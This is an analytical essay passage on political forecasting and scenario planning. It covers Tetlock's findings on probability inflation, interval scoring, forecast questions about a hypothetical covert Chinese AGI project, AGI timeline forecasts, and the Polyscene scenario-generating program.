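The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the best-known study of political forecasting. According to Cato Unbound, he recruited about 280 people whose work involved some forecasting, including economists, intelligence analysts and journalists. When they were completely certain that something would happen, it happened only 80% of the time. Experts who drew on many ideas and doubted all of them, whom Tetlock called "foxes", forecast better than "hedgehogs", who trusted one big theory.

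Scenario exercises turned this strength into a weakness. In his book *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock describes splitting broad possible futures for Canada and Japan into more detailed versions and asking experts how likely each version was. Their probabilities rose as they considered more versions. The outcomes excluded one another and covered every possibility, so the probabilities should have added up to one, but they added up to more. The foxes were affected most, because they could see how almost any of the stories might happen.

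Someone who estimates the chance of a covert project by adding up the ways it could come about will probably get too high a total. The addition is correct, but they will probably have given each way too high a chance. Suppose an official puts the chance of a covert project at 10% and the chance of no project at 90%. He then reads three detailed stories about covert projects and gives each a 10% chance, without changing his 90%. His estimates now add up to 120%, so checking that they total 100% would catch the mistake.

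Scaling the numbers down to total 100% wouldn't correct it, however. The three stories together would still get 30/120, or 25%, two and a half times his original estimate, because he read detailed stories about only one side. If he had also read detailed stories about compliance and raised their chances in the same proportion, scaling would bring him back to 10%. In practice a 90% chance has less room to rise than a 10% one, so some distortion would probably remain. He would do better to go back to the 10% and ask what he had learned from the stories.

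### Wider ranges

Scenario planners could reply that these experiments test the wrong thing, because scenarios are meant to keep people from being too sure of one future. Some evidence supports this. Paul Schoemaker, who had worked with Shell's planners, found that business students tended to give wider ranges for uncertain quantities after working with scenarios. He argued that scenarios use one bias to counter another, because a good story makes a neglected future seem possible and so weakens the reader's overconfidence.

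Later experiments found different effects. Kristine Kuhn and Janet Sniezek found that reading scenarios made people more confident in their forecasts, even when conflicting scenarios led them to give wider ranges. Philipp Meissner and Torsten Wulf found that a scenario exercise made management students' decisions depend less on how the choice was worded. Shardul Phadnis and three colleagues studied experienced transport planners and found no general change in their confidence, but the planners came to favour more flexible investments. Abdelwahed and colleagues describe the evidence that scenario planning reduces bias as mixed, and Scoblic and Tetlock report that forecasters complain of a lack of consistent evidence for its benefits.

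These studies mainly measured what people believed or preferred, and a wider range is an improvement only if the old one was too narrow. Forecasters can test this with a score that penalises both width and error. For an 80% interval from *l* to *u* and a true value *x*, the score is

$$S = (u-l) + 10\times(\text{distance of } x \text{ outside the interval})$$

and lower is better. Suppose a reader of the covert branch takes *AI 2040*'s 80% interval for the compute China could divert, 0.1% to 1.4%, and widens it to between 0.05% and 3%. If the true share is 0.5%, the original interval scores 1.3 and the wider one 2.95, so the reader has made the estimate worse. If the true share is 2%, the original scores 7.3 and the wider one still scores 2.95. Without knowing the true share, nobody can tell whether the scenario helped.

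A better estimate may not change a decision. With the invented costs used earlier for monitoring chip sales and power use, monitoring is worthwhile once the chance of a covert project exceeds 3.3%. A scenario that raises an official's estimate from 5% to 15% doesn't change the best choice, but one that raises it from 1.5% to 4.5% makes monitoring worthwhile. Both are threefold rises, about the size of the difference in the Poland experiment. Bias does the most harm when the official's initial estimate is near a threshold.

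### Joining stories to scores

Scoblic and Tetlock propose combining scenarios with forecasts, which would supply the probabilities that scenarios lack, though only for narrow questions. They report that in a tournament run by an American intelligence research agency, Tetlock's best forecasters scored 30% better than CIA analysts who had access to classified information.

They would break each scenario into a cluster of short-term questions whose answers would indicate which future was emerging. Every question has to pass what they call the clairvoyance test, meaning that someone who could see the future could answer it without asking what it meant. The question "Will China threaten American interests?" fails the test. Officials could respond to changes in the forecasts without waiting for the events themselves.

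As an example, they take four RAND scenarios for China in 2050, from "Triumphant" to "Imploding". Their questions for the triumphant scenario include whether China would control Itu Aba, an island Taiwan holds, at the end of 2020, and whether China's economy would grow by more than 10% in 2023. Both answers turned out to be no, which is some evidence against the scenario but very little evidence about 2050. Another question asks when China's global television network would have a larger weekly audience in Africa than Voice of America. It has no deadline, so it might never be answered, and the American government's 2025 cuts to Voice of America could decide it for reasons unrelated to Chinese power. A question can therefore pass the clairvoyance test without measuring what its author wants to know.

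The best forecasters also do little better than guessing on events three to five years away. *Limits of Prediction*, an article in a CIA journal, similarly argues that intelligence analysts are good at extrapolating from the present but bad at foreseeing a break from it. The covert project in *AI 2040* takes more than a decade, so forecasts could cover its opening moves, such as the diversion of chips, but not whether it would eventually win.

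RAND and the forecasting platform Metaculus have since turned the proposal into a procedure. In *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, Agachi, Jørgensen and Hickman describe how planners write scenarios, break them into drivers and observable signals, and turn the signals into forecasting questions. The planners then use the forecasts to update the scenarios and brief policymakers on the changes. *Integrated Strategic Forecasting* describes the approach as exploratory, so it still needs a trial against ordinary scenario planning.

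The most useful part is a filter that selects questions by the value of their answers. In the earlier example, a government starts monitoring when a sign raises its estimate from 2% to 5.8%. Suppose the sign is a "yes" to a forecasting question, and a "yes" is 60% likely if a project exists and 20% likely if none does. The overall chance of a "yes" is then about 21%, and the monitoring that follows would cut the expected loss by about 1.5 units, so the question is worth 0.21 × 1.5, or about 0.3 units. If the government had started at 20%, it would already be monitoring and neither answer would make it stop, so the question would be worth nothing for this decision.

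### Three questions about a covert project

These are questions that a forecasting team might write.

| Question | Who could settle it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2027, will Epoch AI publish a central estimate of more than 1 million H100e smuggled into China? | Anyone who reads Epoch's publications | Most buyers seem to be ordinary businesses |
| By mid-2028, will at least 20 of 200 named Chinese AI researchers have gone a year with no publication and no known employer? | A panel that checks public records | Some may have retired or joined a secretive company |
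| Will China run a covert AGI project with more than 500,000 H100e at any time before 2030? | Possibly no one outside the project | It may never resolve |

The smuggling question is easy to score, but its answer is weak evidence of a state project. The question about researchers is more informative, but it works only if the team fixes the list of names in advance and agrees on what counts as a known employer.

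Officials most want an answer to the last question. A clairvoyant could answer it, once someone had defined AGI. An ordinary judge could answer "yes" if inspectors found the project, but could never be sure of a "no". Someone who wrote a similar question about Soviet biological weapons in 1975 would have had to wait until 1992 for Moscow to admit the truth.

Forecasting platforms could set a deadline and count the answer as "no" if nobody has found a project by then. But forecasters would then be estimating the chance that a project is found by the deadline, not the chance that one exists. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a project already exists, and spies find real projects at the historical rate of 11% a year. If a project exists, they have about a 30% chance of finding it within three years, so a forecaster who wants a good score should answer 3%. A minister who took this as the chance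 that a project exists would decide that monitoring wasn't worthwhile, although the real chance is three times the threshold for monitoring.

The platform could instead accept an official American statement as proof. That would give a clear answer, but in 2002 that rule would have confirmed Iraqi weapons programmes that didn't exist. The practical course is to score forecasters on the questions that do resolve, then ask those with the best records for an unscored judgement on the one that doesn't.

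### AGI forecasts without a record

Forecasts of AGI itself have a similar problem, because none has resolved yet. Sarma and colleagues reviewed expert surveys, prediction markets, compute-based models and trend extrapolations, and found that all had moved towards earlier dates. The median in a large survey of researchers fell from 2060 to 2047 in a single year, and the Metaculus median fell from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, though for an easier definition of AGI. Sarma and colleagues think that agreement among independent methods strengthens the evidence. It probably does, but less than it appears to, because survey respondents, traders and modellers all see the same new AI systems and read one another's forecasts.

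Waiting a few more years wouldn't do much to identify the better forecasters. Suppose one forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2030 and another gives it 30%. If it doesn't arrive, the result favours the lower forecast by odds of only 9 to 7. Skill on short-term questions may also not carry over to long-term ones. In a tournament on existential risk, the most accurate general forecasters and the subject experts still disagreed substantially about AI after months of structured discussion.

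Sarma and colleagues recommend forecasts of intermediate milestones, independent attempts to break the influential models, and closer links between forecasts and scenarios. These would help, though their review isn't systematic and doesn't test any of them. It also leaves out comparisons between countries, so it gives no probability for a covert Chinese project, or even for China reaching AGI first, and a government that needs such an estimate can't get it from this literature.

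### Branches written by a program

Someone writing scenarios by hand may also miss an important branch. Polyscene, the program by Abdelwahed and colleagues, searches for branches automatically. An analyst lists the actors, their aims, the current situation and the possible events. The program looks for sequences of events, up to a set length, and returns one for each distinct outcome it can reach. It rejects a sequence if an actor does something that serves none of that actor's aims, if an event is unconnected to the rest, or if the outcome is the one everyone expected.

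In the test on six countries, the program's outcomes included all three wars that later broke out. With a limit of five events, the program found eight outcomes, which together put five of the 15 possible pairs of countries at war. Five pairs picked at random would have included all three wars with a probability of (5 × 4 × 3)/(15 × 14 × 13), or about 2%. But beating random choice is a weak test, because anyone who followed the news in January 2021 would have put Iran and Israel, Iran and the United States, and Russia and Ukraine near the top of a list. A fairer comparison would be with lists that informed people had written at the time.

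The plots were less accurate than the outcomes. In the branch where Russia attacks Ukraine, Ukraine first appeals to Iran for support against Russia, but in reality Iran supplied Russia with drones. No branch contained all three wars, because each had only five events, which left room for at most two. The number of events also limited a second test, on shipping. The program found both the blockage of the Suez Canal in 2021 and the later diversion of ships from the Red Sea, but it missed the factory stoppages that followed in January 2024, which needed a longer chain of events.

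A covert project would be a hard case for Polyscene. The story has many steps, and the program could include a hidden project only if the analyst had already listed chip diversion as a possible event and given China a goal that the diversion would serve. The conflict model tracks alliances, sanctions, troops and economies, but not what one government believes about another. An analyst could add all of this, but only after thinking of it, so the program is better at finding combinations that people overlook than at finding possibilities that never occurred to them.

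Polyscene doesn't rank its branches by likelihood, so that familiar futures get no advantage. The officials who read them therefore have to supply the probabilities, and Tetlock's exercises suggest that they would do it badly. If they gave each of the eight outcomes a 20% chance, the total would be 160%. A program that can produce hundreds of branches would make the problem worse unless officials set their overall probabilities before reading any of the branches.
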